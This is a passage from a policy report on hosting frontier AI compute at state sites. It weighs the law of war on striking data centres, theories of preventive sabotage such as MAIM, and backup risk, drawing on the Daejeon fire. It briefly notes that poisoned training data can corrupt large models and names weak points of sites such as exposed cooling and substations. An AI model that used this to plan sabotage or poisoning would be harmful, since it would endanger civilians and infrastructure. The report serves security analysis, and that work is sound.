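On March 11 a strike destroyed a building of the state-run Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. The Jerusalem Post called the building the bank's data centre, Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) called it a security centre, and Iran's Mehr news agency called it an administrative building. Under the narrower reading of the law, paying soldiers falls well short of contributing to military action. The American reading, which also allows attacks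 on whatever sustains a war, makes the bank easier to justify as a target.

The case closest to frontier compute is the information technology centre of Sharif University of Technology in Iran. In an open letter, the university's president wrote that a US-Israeli airstrike on April 6 had destroyed the centre's servers and decades of research data. The centre supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). A professor there called the university purely academic. The United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned it for allegedly working with Iran's military and nuclear programmes, and Israel had said it would attack military infrastructure inside academic institutions. The legal test depends on what the servers were doing that week, which none of this establishes. The centre was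 on an ordinary campus, and suspicion about the university's research appears to have been enough to make it a target.

### Four hypothetical sites

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for the public in its own building and has no military customers. The building is a civilian object. An army might buy the model next year, but that possibility does not satisfy "purpose", which requires future military use to be close to certain. The case is harder if the company has already agreed to supply the finished model to an air force. The building then resembles a steelworks that has tank factories among its many customers. The Pentagon's manual would make it fairly easy to call this an effective contribution, but a lawyer who insists on a proximate link would probably disagree.

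A commercial data centre doesn't become a lawful target just because one customer among hundreds does classified work there, since that work could be as ordinary as payroll. If the customer is an intelligence agency that uses the centre to pick targets, the prevailing view is that the entire building becomes a military objective, including the racks that serve banks and hospitals. An attacker will seldom know this, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or where each one's work runs, and the work can move between buildings. An attacker who follows the rule that a building is presumed civilian in case of doubt will often have to leave it alone, while one who guesses correctly may destroy it without owing the owner compensation. In 1898 the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables, which carried Spanish government messages, and in 1923, as Abuwasel recounts, an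 international tribunal refused the company compensation.

A private data centre on leased land inside an air base is the most important case for state hosting, because the leases planned at Fort Bliss and Dugway are of this kind. Runways and hangars are military objectives, but a civilian building doesn't become one by standing next to them. Moffet and Travers suggest that a data centre may qualify by location when it is inside a secure military area, though their example, computing close to the troops who need it, seems to depend as much on how the centre is used as on where it is. Lawyers also disagree about whether civilian buildings inside a base count separately from the base. Even if the centre keeps its protection, an enemy can lawfully bomb the runway and damage the centre, so long as the civilian harm isn't excessive.

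The lease may still determine whether the building is a lawful target, because the Army would take its rent in computing capacity. If the Army drew that capacity from the chips on the site and used them to plan operations, that use would make the building a lawful target. If it used them for payroll and recruitment, the building probably wouldn't be one, but an enemy who saw a data centre inside a base on satellite pictures would have less reason to presume it was civilian. An enemy would have even more reason to infer military use if the base were abroad, because the rules on where cloud companies may keep military data favour American bases.

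The last site is a state centre training a model to select targets for the armed forces. It meets the first condition by use and purpose, and perhaps by nature too. Only the second condition is open to argument. If the model is two years from service and the war looks likely to end within weeks, the advantage from destroying the centre may be too speculative. In a longer war the advantage would be definite enough. British bombers attacked the German rocket research station at Peenemünde in August 1943, more than a year before the first V-2 fell on London, and few lawyers today would deny that the station was a military objective.

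### Counting civilian harm

The law of war limits attacks even on lawful targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. A data centre that serves both an army and the public is a dual-use object, and states disagree about what to count when judging whether an attack on it is proportionate.

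A building might hold 1,000 servers, of which 50 run a military system and 950 serve civilians. If an attacker can't hit only part of the building, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as military. On their view, damage to the 950 civilian servers is not weighed against the military advantage of the attack. The ICRC holds the opposite view, which also has wide support, that an attacker must count every server it can identify as purely civilian. The attacker must also consider whether a cyber operation, or a strike on one hall, would achieve the same result with less damage. Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a mixed centre may be indiscriminate, since a bomb can't distinguish one server from another.

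Both views count harm to staff inside the building and people living nearby, as well as foreseeable physical harm further away, for instance to patients whose hospital loses its records. Neither counts mere inconvenience, so the Dubai residents who couldn't reach their bank accounts would matter to the calculation only if the outage led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a system's loss of function counts as damage when nobody is hurt, or whether data is an "object" that the law protects. If data isn't protected, the customer data that Amazon permanently lost in Bahrain would not count in itself.

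This disagreement matters most for a state site that also serves the public, as a site holding every copy of a model's weights would have to. If the same building also ran the army's systems, America's own doctrine would let an enemy ignore the damage to the civilian machines. Concentration also increases the military advantage of an attack, because destroying the only site that can run an army's model is worth more than destroying one of ten such sites, and a larger advantage can justify more civilian harm.

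### Separating military from civilian systems

Supporters of dedicated military sites have a strong counterargument, which is that the law also requires the defender to take all feasible precautions, known as passive precautions, to protect its own civilians from attacks. Moffet and Travers compare a data centre that does military work to a munitions factory, which a state should not put in a residential area, and conclude that states should physically separate military data centres from civilian ones. On this view, a dedicated site is a better target for the enemy, and this is partly intended, because a strike on it would leave banks and hospitals running.

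Just Security describes several ways to separate military computing from civilian computing. A state can run military systems only in its own centres, as South Korea does with its Defense Integrated Data Center. When North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. An army can also buy self-contained modules, such as those Amazon makes for the Pentagon, and keep them away from buildings that serve the public. If it has to share a building, it can avoid one that handles health records or banking. The duty to separate the two extends only to what is feasible, and Israel has argued that its own data centres can't match the chips and storage of the large cloud companies. An army in that position may need commercial help, though it could still ask for a separate building.

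The reply works for military systems but doesn't automatically extend to frontier compute in general. Most of what a thief would want is commercial, including models that companies sell to the public and unreleased ones they will sell next. Moving these onto a base puts civilian machines beside military ones, when the precaution requires keeping them apart. It would also endanger the researchers who work there, who remain civilians. A government could avoid much of this by keeping military work off the site or putting it in a separate building some distance away. Since 25,000 chips can train a frontier model, an army project doesn't need to share a hall with commercial work.

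### Whether a base is easier to defend

The data centres that Iran struck were commercial, and their owners hadn't prepared them for war. Fences and cameras stop intruders on the ground. Kahn explains that a data centre's cooling units and generators often stand in the open, and an attacker who disables enough of them can shut the site down without hitting a server. UNIDIR adds that the largest sites are the size of small cities, hard to hide and very expensive to protect from missiles. A military base can have radar, interceptors and hardened buildings, so a data centre there might survive drones that would cripple a commercial one.

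Compute housed on a military base is also exposed to attacks on the base. Iran fired at US forces throughout the war, and Barton and Niranjan's *Iran conflict 2026* reports an attack on Diego Garcia, a base in the middle of the Indian Ocean. Distance doesn't fully protect bases at home either. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used small drones smuggled into Russia in lorries to damage bombers at several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

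A government can also defend a site it doesn't host. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that after the Gulf strikes, a former US National Security Council official suggested that companies building in the region might need missile defence for their data centres, and that the UAE was considering putting some underground. A military base already has defences, but a data centre there would sit near other facilities that an enemy has separate reasons to attack.

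### Which premises survive

Armies may attack military objectives, provided that they respect proportionality and take precautions. State hosting does not by itself make compute a military objective, since a government could guard a purely commercial cluster for years without its chips contributing to military action. Hosting can still put lawful targets at the site. An enemy may attack soldiers guarding the gate at almost any time in a war, as well as any air-defence battery beside the building. Using civilian police or private guards would not create such targets.

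Private ownership does not protect a data centre from lawful attack if an army runs its operations there. The US military already uses frontier models through commercial clouds, and the private buildings doing that work are as lawful to attack as they would be on a base. The weakest premise in the case against state hosting is therefore that private compute would have kept its protection. State hosting does have a legal disadvantage, but it is narrower than critics suppose. An enemy that takes seriously the rule presuming civilian status in cases of doubt may hesitate to attack an unmarked commercial building, and would hesitate less if the building were on a military base.

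How much that hesitation protects a data centre depends on the enemy. It didn't protect Amazon's in March 2026, when Iran struck buildings whose military role it probably didn't know. A government that cares more about its legal reputation, or that fears retaliation against its own data centres, might hold back. That possibility is a reason to put a cluster that does no military work on a private site away from any base. A cluster that trains models for the armed forces has little protection left to lose, and putting it on a separate, defended site is safer for everybody else.

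## Whether a state AI project invites sabotage before any war

A rival could also attack frontier compute in peacetime to hold back another country's AI. The best-known account of such preventive sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, and that a government crash programme to build it would provoke attacks and leave everyone less secure.

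### The theory of mutual sabotage

The argument is that if only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons faster than others could counter them, perhaps including defences that made other countries' nuclear missiles useless. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise to use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the developers lost control of the system, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project. They would also have the means, because frontier training depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, on chips from a fragile supply chain, and on companies with weak security.

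Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each could destroy the other in retaliation. The analogy is loose because a state practising MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack.

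The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, starting with espionage to find out how far the rival has got. Next, insiders or hackers covertly degrade training runs. If that fails, the attacking state moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and then to physical strikes on the data centres. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The earlier steps give the rival a chance to back down. The activity most likely to justify escalation is an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and design their own successors.

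*Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments to put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians and be less likely to start a war. Of the two Army sites under negotiation, Dugway, in the Utah desert, fits this advice better than Fort Bliss, which borders El Paso. But a remote site also makes a strike more tempting, because an attacker who expects few deaths will expect a milder response.

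"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because a rival would detect it and would not accept permanent inferiority. Satellites can spot the buildings and their heat, and the rival could respond with sabotage or a crash programme of its own. The objection is to the bid for a monopoly, whoever guards the site. A company would alarm rivals for the same reason if it began an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, in a rented commercial data centre. Rivals would not necessarily be alarmed by soldiers guarding a cluster that serves chatbots to the public.

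### Criticisms and replies

States can act on this theory only if they can tell how close a rival is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and buildings, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. States could also overestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a dash to superintelligence, and recommend sabotage. Each side would know the other might make this mistake, which gives both a reason to attack first.

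Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without any theory of deterrence. They want to reduce the dangers through inspections and other verification, and think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspectors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already called this reasoning circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies and needs a believable threat to get the inspections.

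Critics also doubt that there is a clear line to enforce. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that nobody can mistake the launch of nuclear missiles, whereas a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that it is very late to react once research is fully automated. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence. They also think that vague lines can deter, since nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never defined exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear reply. The comparison is imperfect because everyone notices a blackout, while AI systems can take over a laboratory's research gradually.

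The dispute about lasting delay matters more for where to put the chips. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that he thinks the threat lacks credibility, partly because there are hundreds of possible targets. Kaplan's figure for training compute strengthens this criticism, because a company could resume training on a small part of its remaining chips. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also question the logic of the threat in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project an enemy wrecks, so it may as well carry on.

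Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined rival might carry on despite the threat of sabotage. They think the threat would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming research methods. This is easier to defend than the stronger claim that sabotage keeps anyone from reaching superintelligence.

The last dispute is over escalation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be tempted to attack anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder is safer than improvisation. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some formal support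 to their premise that states will be tempted. Its simplest game is a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow faster if they cooperated than if they sabotaged each other, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other chooses. This result follows from the payoffs that define a prisoner's dilemma, so it supports the premise only if the real choice has those payoffs, which fear of nuclear war could easily change.

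### What hosting changes

A simple inequality separates the effect of hosting from the rest of this debate. Let *p* be the chance that an attack causes real delay, *G* the value of that delay to the rival, and *C* the expected cost of retaliation. The rival attacks when

*p* × *G* > *C*.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, studies the same pressures with more variables. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2025), they write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expect a rival's AI to leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and believe that force could prevent this without a general war. In the inequality, that means a high *G*, a high *p* and a tolerable *C*.

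The numbers below are invented and serve only to show the structure.

| Case | *p* | *G* | *p* × *G* | *C* | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private compute spread over several sites | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 80 | No |
| One concentrated site with a visible state purpose | 0.8 | 120 | 96 | 80 | Yes |
| The same site, with retaliation for attacking state property | 0.8 | 120 | 96 | 100 | No |
| One concentrated private site | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 80 | No, but only just |
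| Several state-secured sites | 0.6 | 120 | 72 | 100 | No |

Concentration raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.8, because less remains to carry on the work after a successful attack. Visible state purpose raises *G* from 100 to 120, because the rival now expects the finished model to serve the armed forces. Neither change alone would make an attack worthwhile, but together they do. The site's sovereign status then raises *C* to 100, because damaging a government installation and perhaps killing its guards is a graver provocation than damaging a company's building. That is just enough to prevent the attack, which would become worthwhile again if *p* rose to 0.84.

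Hosting alone accounts for only some of these changes. A private company that put everything on one campus would have the same high *p*, and a government could guard five sites as well as one. With these numbers, several state-secured sites are much further from the threshold than one private campus. But this result assumes that sovereign status adds a good deal to *C*, which it might not do on home soil, because a missile strike on a private company's data centre in Ohio would already be an attack on the United States.

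The inequality also assumes that leaders decide by expected value. A cautious leader might hold back even when *p* × *G* is larger than *C*, and a frightened one might attack when it is smaller.

### How a rival would read a guarded site

*G* rises only if a rival takes state hosting as a sign of a military programme. Iran's Fordow enrichment plant shows how this can happen. Iran built it inside a mountain, on a Revolutionary Guards base, and when Western leaders revealed it in 2009 they cited its size and layout as evidence that it was not for peaceful use. American aircraft bombed it in June 2025. But Iran had also concealed the plant from international inspectors, and enriched uranium can obviously be used in bombs. A data centre on an American base, which the Army advertises and a company fills with commercial chips, would give a rival much weaker grounds for suspicion.

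A merger of the laboratories would be a stronger signal. Forethought suggested that it might provoke China to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, and might lead China to centralise its own projects. If Congress funded a programme as a new Manhattan Project, that description would also signal a military purpose, even if all the programme's chips were in commercial buildings.

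The counter-argument is that rivals already treat the leading private laboratories as national assets, so *G* is high wherever the chips are. Arnold thinks it is safe to assume that China watches OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as government research sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) counts planned commercial clusters in the Gulf among America's strategic assets. During the 2026 war Iran declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes urged the US government to consider strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese system with human-level abilities, if necessary before the system is finished. According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes wanted agencies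 to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes. Several of China's leading developers are private companies, which would not exempt their data centres from attack.

The counter-argument is stronger if the state only hosts the chips. A rival that fears what a model can do will also fear it in a company's building, especially if the company already sells to the armed forces. Moving the chips onto a base probably adds a little to *G*. Putting officers in charge of the research or closing commercial competitors would add more. Most of the published debate is American, though, and we can largely only guess how Chinese officials would interpret such steps.

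Better security could itself raise *G*, because a rival that can steal a model has less need to delay its development. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending *Superintelligence Strategy*, counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. This risk would apply to any site that prevented theft, whether state-hosted or private.

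A sealed site is also harder for a rival to understand. If Arnold is right that Chinese intelligence now learns a lot from the lax security of American companies, it would know less about the purpose of a project under military guard and might assume the worst.

### Covert and digital sabotage

A rival would probably try covert methods long before missiles, because retaliation requires knowing whom to blame. Suppose a covert attack has a 0.3 chance of causing real delay and the victim has a 0.25 chance of identifying the attacker. On the invented figures used above, the rival's expected gain from attacking a private site is 0.3 × 100 = 30, and its expected loss is 0.25 × 80 = 20. For a state-secured site the figures are 36 and 25. The rival attacks in both cases, so sovereign status hardly helps. Now suppose isolated networks cut the chance of causing real delay to 0.2. The expected gain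 and loss are then 24 and 25 for the state site, and 20 and 20 for the private site, so neither attack is worth making. Good security protects against covert sabotage better than sovereign status does, and a government can require it of private sites.

The simplest digital attack corrupts a training run. Developers track a model's performance closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last sound one. MIRI therefore expects them to lose the work done since that copy, although they may not notice the damage at once. Poisoned training data is harder to catch, and guarding the building doesn't keep it out if the company brings it in itself. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stayed nearly constant as the training set grew, so poisoning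 even a very large model takes little effort.

Other attacks would damage machinery, for instance through the controls for cooling and power. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by making them spin at damaging speeds, even though the plant was a guarded government site with no direct connection to the internet. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. It expects a similar weapon to do no better against AI chips, because they are of different types, belong to different organisations, and have operators who can switch off the power when they notice something wrong. A single state-secured site with one kind of chip and one operator would lack much of this protection, but so would a private campus built the same way.

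In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. Espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes had not halted AI development altogether in any game the essay's author had seen. The sample is small and the players knew it was a game, but the result suggests that a state should expect continual interference with its project rather than one decisive attack.

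Clancy and Naugle (2026) built a systems model of this contest in *AI Sovereignty*. It runs from a single rack of chips to the data centre to the country's total computing power, and includes the inputs each level needs, such as electricity, water, data and skilled staff. When an input runs short, the country invests in more of it, but growth stalls until new power stations are built or engineers are trained. A rival can target whichever input is scarcest. The two countries in the model are symmetrical, and each can spend effort on expanding its own inputs or degrading the other's.

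The model is a diagram of causes and effects, without a simulation, so it can't show how likely sabotage is or which target a rival would choose. It still helps show how much of what a rival could target lies outside a site's secured perimeter. Clancy and Naugle suggest, for example, that a foreign power could stir up existing local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects that supply them. Building on federal land might spare a state site some planning disputes, but its power lines would still have to cross other people's land. The model also assumes that national power in AI can be measured by total computing capacity, without distinguishing between government and private chips, and this assumption makes private laboratories look like national assets.

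### Defending very large sites

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, examined the largest campuses now planned in the United States, including an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas and a proposed 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah with a nine-gigawatt power station and its own gas pipeline. They argue that such projects concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places, and that planners must consider sabotage and cyberattack as well as conventional strikes. Distance from enemies gives sites inside the United States or China some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks, but much less against a saboteur at a pumping station or substation many miles from the chips.

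A state can reduce some of these weaknesses by having soldiers patrol a pipeline or giving a base its own generators. Brookings doubts that even expensive measures, such as underground halls and air defences, would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. A private campus of the same size would have the same weaknesses and fewer people to protect it, so state hosting probably lowers *p* somewhat at any given site.

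Specialists disagree about whether to make AI projects harder to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could mistake for a drastic escalation, and they would take heavy protection combined with a refusal to be transparent as confirming hostile intent. Several RAND researchers prefer resilience. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to absorb attacks and keep its options open whoever gets ahead.

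Dispersal is the easiest of these measures to reconcile with both camps, because it lowers *p* without surrounding one conspicuous site with missile batteries. But supporters of state hosting would find it awkward, because each extra site that can take over the work needs its own guards, vetted staff and copy of the weights.

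## Whether concentration creates a single point of failure

Critics say that state hosting would create a single point of failure. A data centre can fail without being attacked, because batteries catch fire and cooling systems break down. A country with all its frontier compute in one place could lose it through an electrician's mistake. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a rise in such failures, though part of the rise may reflect the number of new data centres. The damage from an accident depends on what it destroys, because some parts of an AI project can be copied in minutes while others take years to replace.

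### What an accident could destroy

The weights are the easiest part to protect. The two-terabyte model used as an example earlier fits on one disk, and a fast link between data centres can copy it in a few minutes. If the original building burns down, staff can load the copy onto any suitable chips.

A training run in progress needs a larger backup, called a checkpoint, which holds the half-trained weights and the running averages that the training software uses to calculate its next adjustment. With the usual methods, a checkpoint is about seven times the size of the finished weights, or 14 terabytes for the example model. Operators save checkpoints often because chips fail often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. If a fire destroys the building, a company that sends one checkpoint a day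 to another site loses at most a day's work from a four-month run, but a company that kept every checkpoint in the building has to start the run again.

Strong security makes these backups harder. Over the one-megabit-per-second link in the earlier SL5 example, a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take about three and a half years to send. Staff would have to carry encrypted disks out of the building instead, which the guards are there partly to prevent.

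Keeping a service running after a site fails takes spare chips as well as a copy of the weights. In the most reliable arrangement, called active-active, two sites share the traffic all the time, and either can handle it alone. A cheaper arrangement keeps a smaller site on standby and switches to it within hours. The cheapest option is to copy only the data, in which case staff have to find machines to run the service on after the failure.

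Replacing the chips takes months at best. xAI got its first large cluster running in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an existing factory building. Large power transformers can take two years or more to arrive. Iranian drones disabled several of Amazon's cloud zones in the Gulf almost simultaneously, and repairs were still unfinished six months later. A company with other data centres can recover much faster by moving the work, since 25,000 chips are enough for many frontier training runs. But if the rules allow model weights only inside state-secured facilities, it cannot use its commercial data centres as backups.

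Specialised staff are the hardest to replace. Few people have run a frontier training project, and a new recruit at a state site may wait more than six months for a security clearance. Copies of the weights in another city are of limited use if a fire at the main site kills everyone who knows how to train and run the model.

### How many sites there are

The single-point-of-failure argument applies to state hosting only if there are few secure sites. A government that guards ten sites avoids the problem, and a private company can create it by putting all its compute on one campus.

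Security costs and staffing are reasons to expect few secure sites. Each site needs guards, shielded rooms and air defences, and much of their cost doesn't depend on how many chips the site holds, so one large site is cheaper to secure than several small ones. Vetted staff are also scarce. However, the US Army has invited proposals for data centres at nine bases, and the Energy Department has been leasing land in several states.

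Having several sites doesn't by itself provide backups. If nine companies each leased a hall on a different base, each company would still have a single point of failure unless it kept copies at another company's base. The country would be better protected, because a fire at one base would leave the other eight companies working.

### The arithmetic of backup sites

Suppose each site has a 2% chance per year of an accident that makes everything stored there unrecoverable. These figures are invented, like those in the sabotage example. With one site, the yearly chance of losing everything is 2%. With three sites that each hold a full copy and fail independently, it is 0.02³, or 0.0008% (one in 125,000).

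Real sites don't fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent backups together, such as a faulty software update installed everywhere on the same night. If *q* is each site's yearly risk, *β* is the share of that risk that comes from causes common to all the sites, and *n* is the number of sites, the chance of losing everything is very nearly

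*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ.

Suppose each of three sites has a 2% chance of failing (*q*), and a tenth of that risk (*β*) comes from causes that would disable all of them at once. Shared causes then add 0.2% to the chance of losing every site, while separate failures that happen to coincide add only about 0.0006%. The total is about 0.2%, some 250 times the figure for independent sites. Adding more sites can't bring it below 0.2%, so to reduce it further the operator has to make the sites less alike.

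Spreading compute across more sites raises the chance of an accident. With three independent sites, the chance that at least one suffers a lasting loss in a given year is 5.9%. But each loss is smaller than it would be if all the compute were at one site, and the copies at the other two sites survive.

Backups improve availability but raise the risk of theft. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one of three copies is stolen is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

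| Sites with a full copy | Chance of losing every copy, independent sites | Chance of losing every copy, a tenth of the risk shared | Chance that a thief gets at least one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.23% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 5 | practically zero | 0.2% | 4.9% |

On these figures, the second copy is usually worth having. With shared causes included, it reduces the risk of losing every copy by nearly 1.8 percentage points and adds one point of theft risk. A third copy adds about another point of theft risk but reduces the risk of loss by only 0.03 points, so it is worth having only if losing the model would be about thirty times as bad as having it stolen. A company with no other way to serve its customers might consider loss that much worse, but a government that is mainly afraid of China probably wouldn't.

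The table overstates the conflict in two ways. First, thefts can have common causes too, since the same corrupt employee or software flaw may give a thief access to every site. If half of each copy's theft risk is shared, three copies have a combined theft risk of about 2% instead of 3%. Second, stored copies are safer than working ones. An operator can encrypt a backup, lock it in a vault and keep the key elsewhere, so a thief needs both the copy and the key. The key then becomes a single point of failure, because losing it makes every encrypted copy useless. A locked-up copy also can't serve users, so a site that has to take over within minutes needs a working copy, which carries the full risk of theft.

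### The fire at Daejeon

South Korea's government has already lost a concentrated state site to a fire. Its National Information Resources Service ran some 1,600 government systems at three centres, about 40% of them in the city of Daejeon, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers there were moving lithium-ion backup batteries out of a fifth-floor server room when one sparked and caught fire. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the service was moving the batteries to the basement because a 2022 fire at a private data centre in Pangyo had shown the danger of keeping them beside servers.

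*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a reform plan from South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), describes a fire that lasted nearly 22 hours and gutted one server room. All 709 systems in the building stopped, because the undamaged servers, though separate machines, depended on the same building. Staff cut the power to the burning room at 23:02 and shut down everything else between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning. They did not restart any systems until the evening of September 28, after repairing the cooling equipment on the lower floors. Another server room on the fifth floor had no power until October 11, after workers had cleaned out the dust.

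The fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon disrupted the postal service, the 119 emergency line and public warning systems (Lee, 2025, *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*). Hospitals and laboratories could no longer report infectious diseases through the national system. Engineers restored 693 systems at Daejeon by November 14 and moved the other 16 to the centre at Daegu, where the last came back on December 30, 95 days after the fire.

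Some of the data was never recovered. G-Drive, the government's cloud drive for officials, had about 125,000 users, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup, allegedly because it was too large. About sixty checkpoints of the example model would take up the same space, so a developer that wanted to keep many checkpoints would also be tempted not to back them up.

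The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) describes how the original contractor passed the work to another company, which passed it to two unlicensed firms. Their workers switched off only one of the eight battery racks before taking them apart. The auditor put the damage, including the cost to the public, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million). The service had estimated 59.7 billion won.

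The findings on backups are the most relevant to frontier compute. Herald Business's *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재* (2026) ("Auditors call data centre fire a man-made disaster") reports that 237 of the 709 systems kept the original data and the backup in the same server room. Only 54 had a disaster recovery system, and staff managed to use seven of those. None of the 96 systems destroyed in the fire had a spare server elsewhere, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The service had also set no target times for restoring systems, so it began with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore. South Korea had two other state centres, but without live copies of the Daejeon systems, they could do little to help.

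Secrecy made matters worse. The service had refused to let the fire agency inspect the building because the server rooms were a security zone. Herald Business dates the refusal to May 2024, while The Korea Times puts it five months before the fire. An inspection might not have changed much, because the service already knew that the batteries were in the wrong place. But the fire agency's acting chief told parliament that firefighters also had trouble getting the building's blueprints during the fire (Asia Business Daily, *Acting Fire Agency Chief*, 2025). When they arrived, the service asked them not to spray water on the equipment, and they began spraying about three hours after the fire started. A secured frontier site would need a way to admit firefighters and give them plans of the building.

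The case also bears on private sites that follow government rules. After the Pangyo fire, South Korea tightened the safety law for private data centres but didn't tighten practice at its own. In June 2025, 69.5% of the facilities running the most important public systems still hadn't put their batteries in a separate room.

The National AI Strategy Committee blamed the fire partly on closed systems that the government builds and runs itself, and it wants to move most government data to private clouds. Its working group included executives from Kakao, Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, which could profit from the move. The plan still keeps classified data under state control, though some of it may sit in rented private data halls. Frontier model weights would presumably be treated as classified data.

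Under the plan, South Korea budgeted 212 billion won in 2026 for active-active recovery of 13 systems and 94 billion won for copying the data of 121 others. That is about 16 billion won per system for the first method and 0.8 billion for the second, although the systems in the first group are probably larger. Distance is another constraint. The Interior Ministry advised the working group that recovery can be almost instant if the second centre is within 50 kilometres, but an earthquake or a regional power failure could then stop both.

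Progress since the fire has been gradual. ZDNet Korea's *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검* (2026) ("Interior minister inspects Daejeon data centre") reports that by September 2026 the service had moved the batteries and was planning disaster recovery for 97 major systems by 2028 and live copying of data to a backup centre at Gongju. The service plans to close the Daejeon centre in 2030. 최 (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*, reports a target of restoring the most important systems within one hour of a disaster.

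The Daejeon data centre is an imperfect comparison for a frontier AI site. It ran hundreds of unrelated systems in a telecoms company's former laboratory, whereas a new AI site would have one main tenant, modern equipment and engineers who restore checkpoints every day. Much of the damage at Daejeon was also due to neglect, which can happen at private companies too.

### A private fire in Strasbourg

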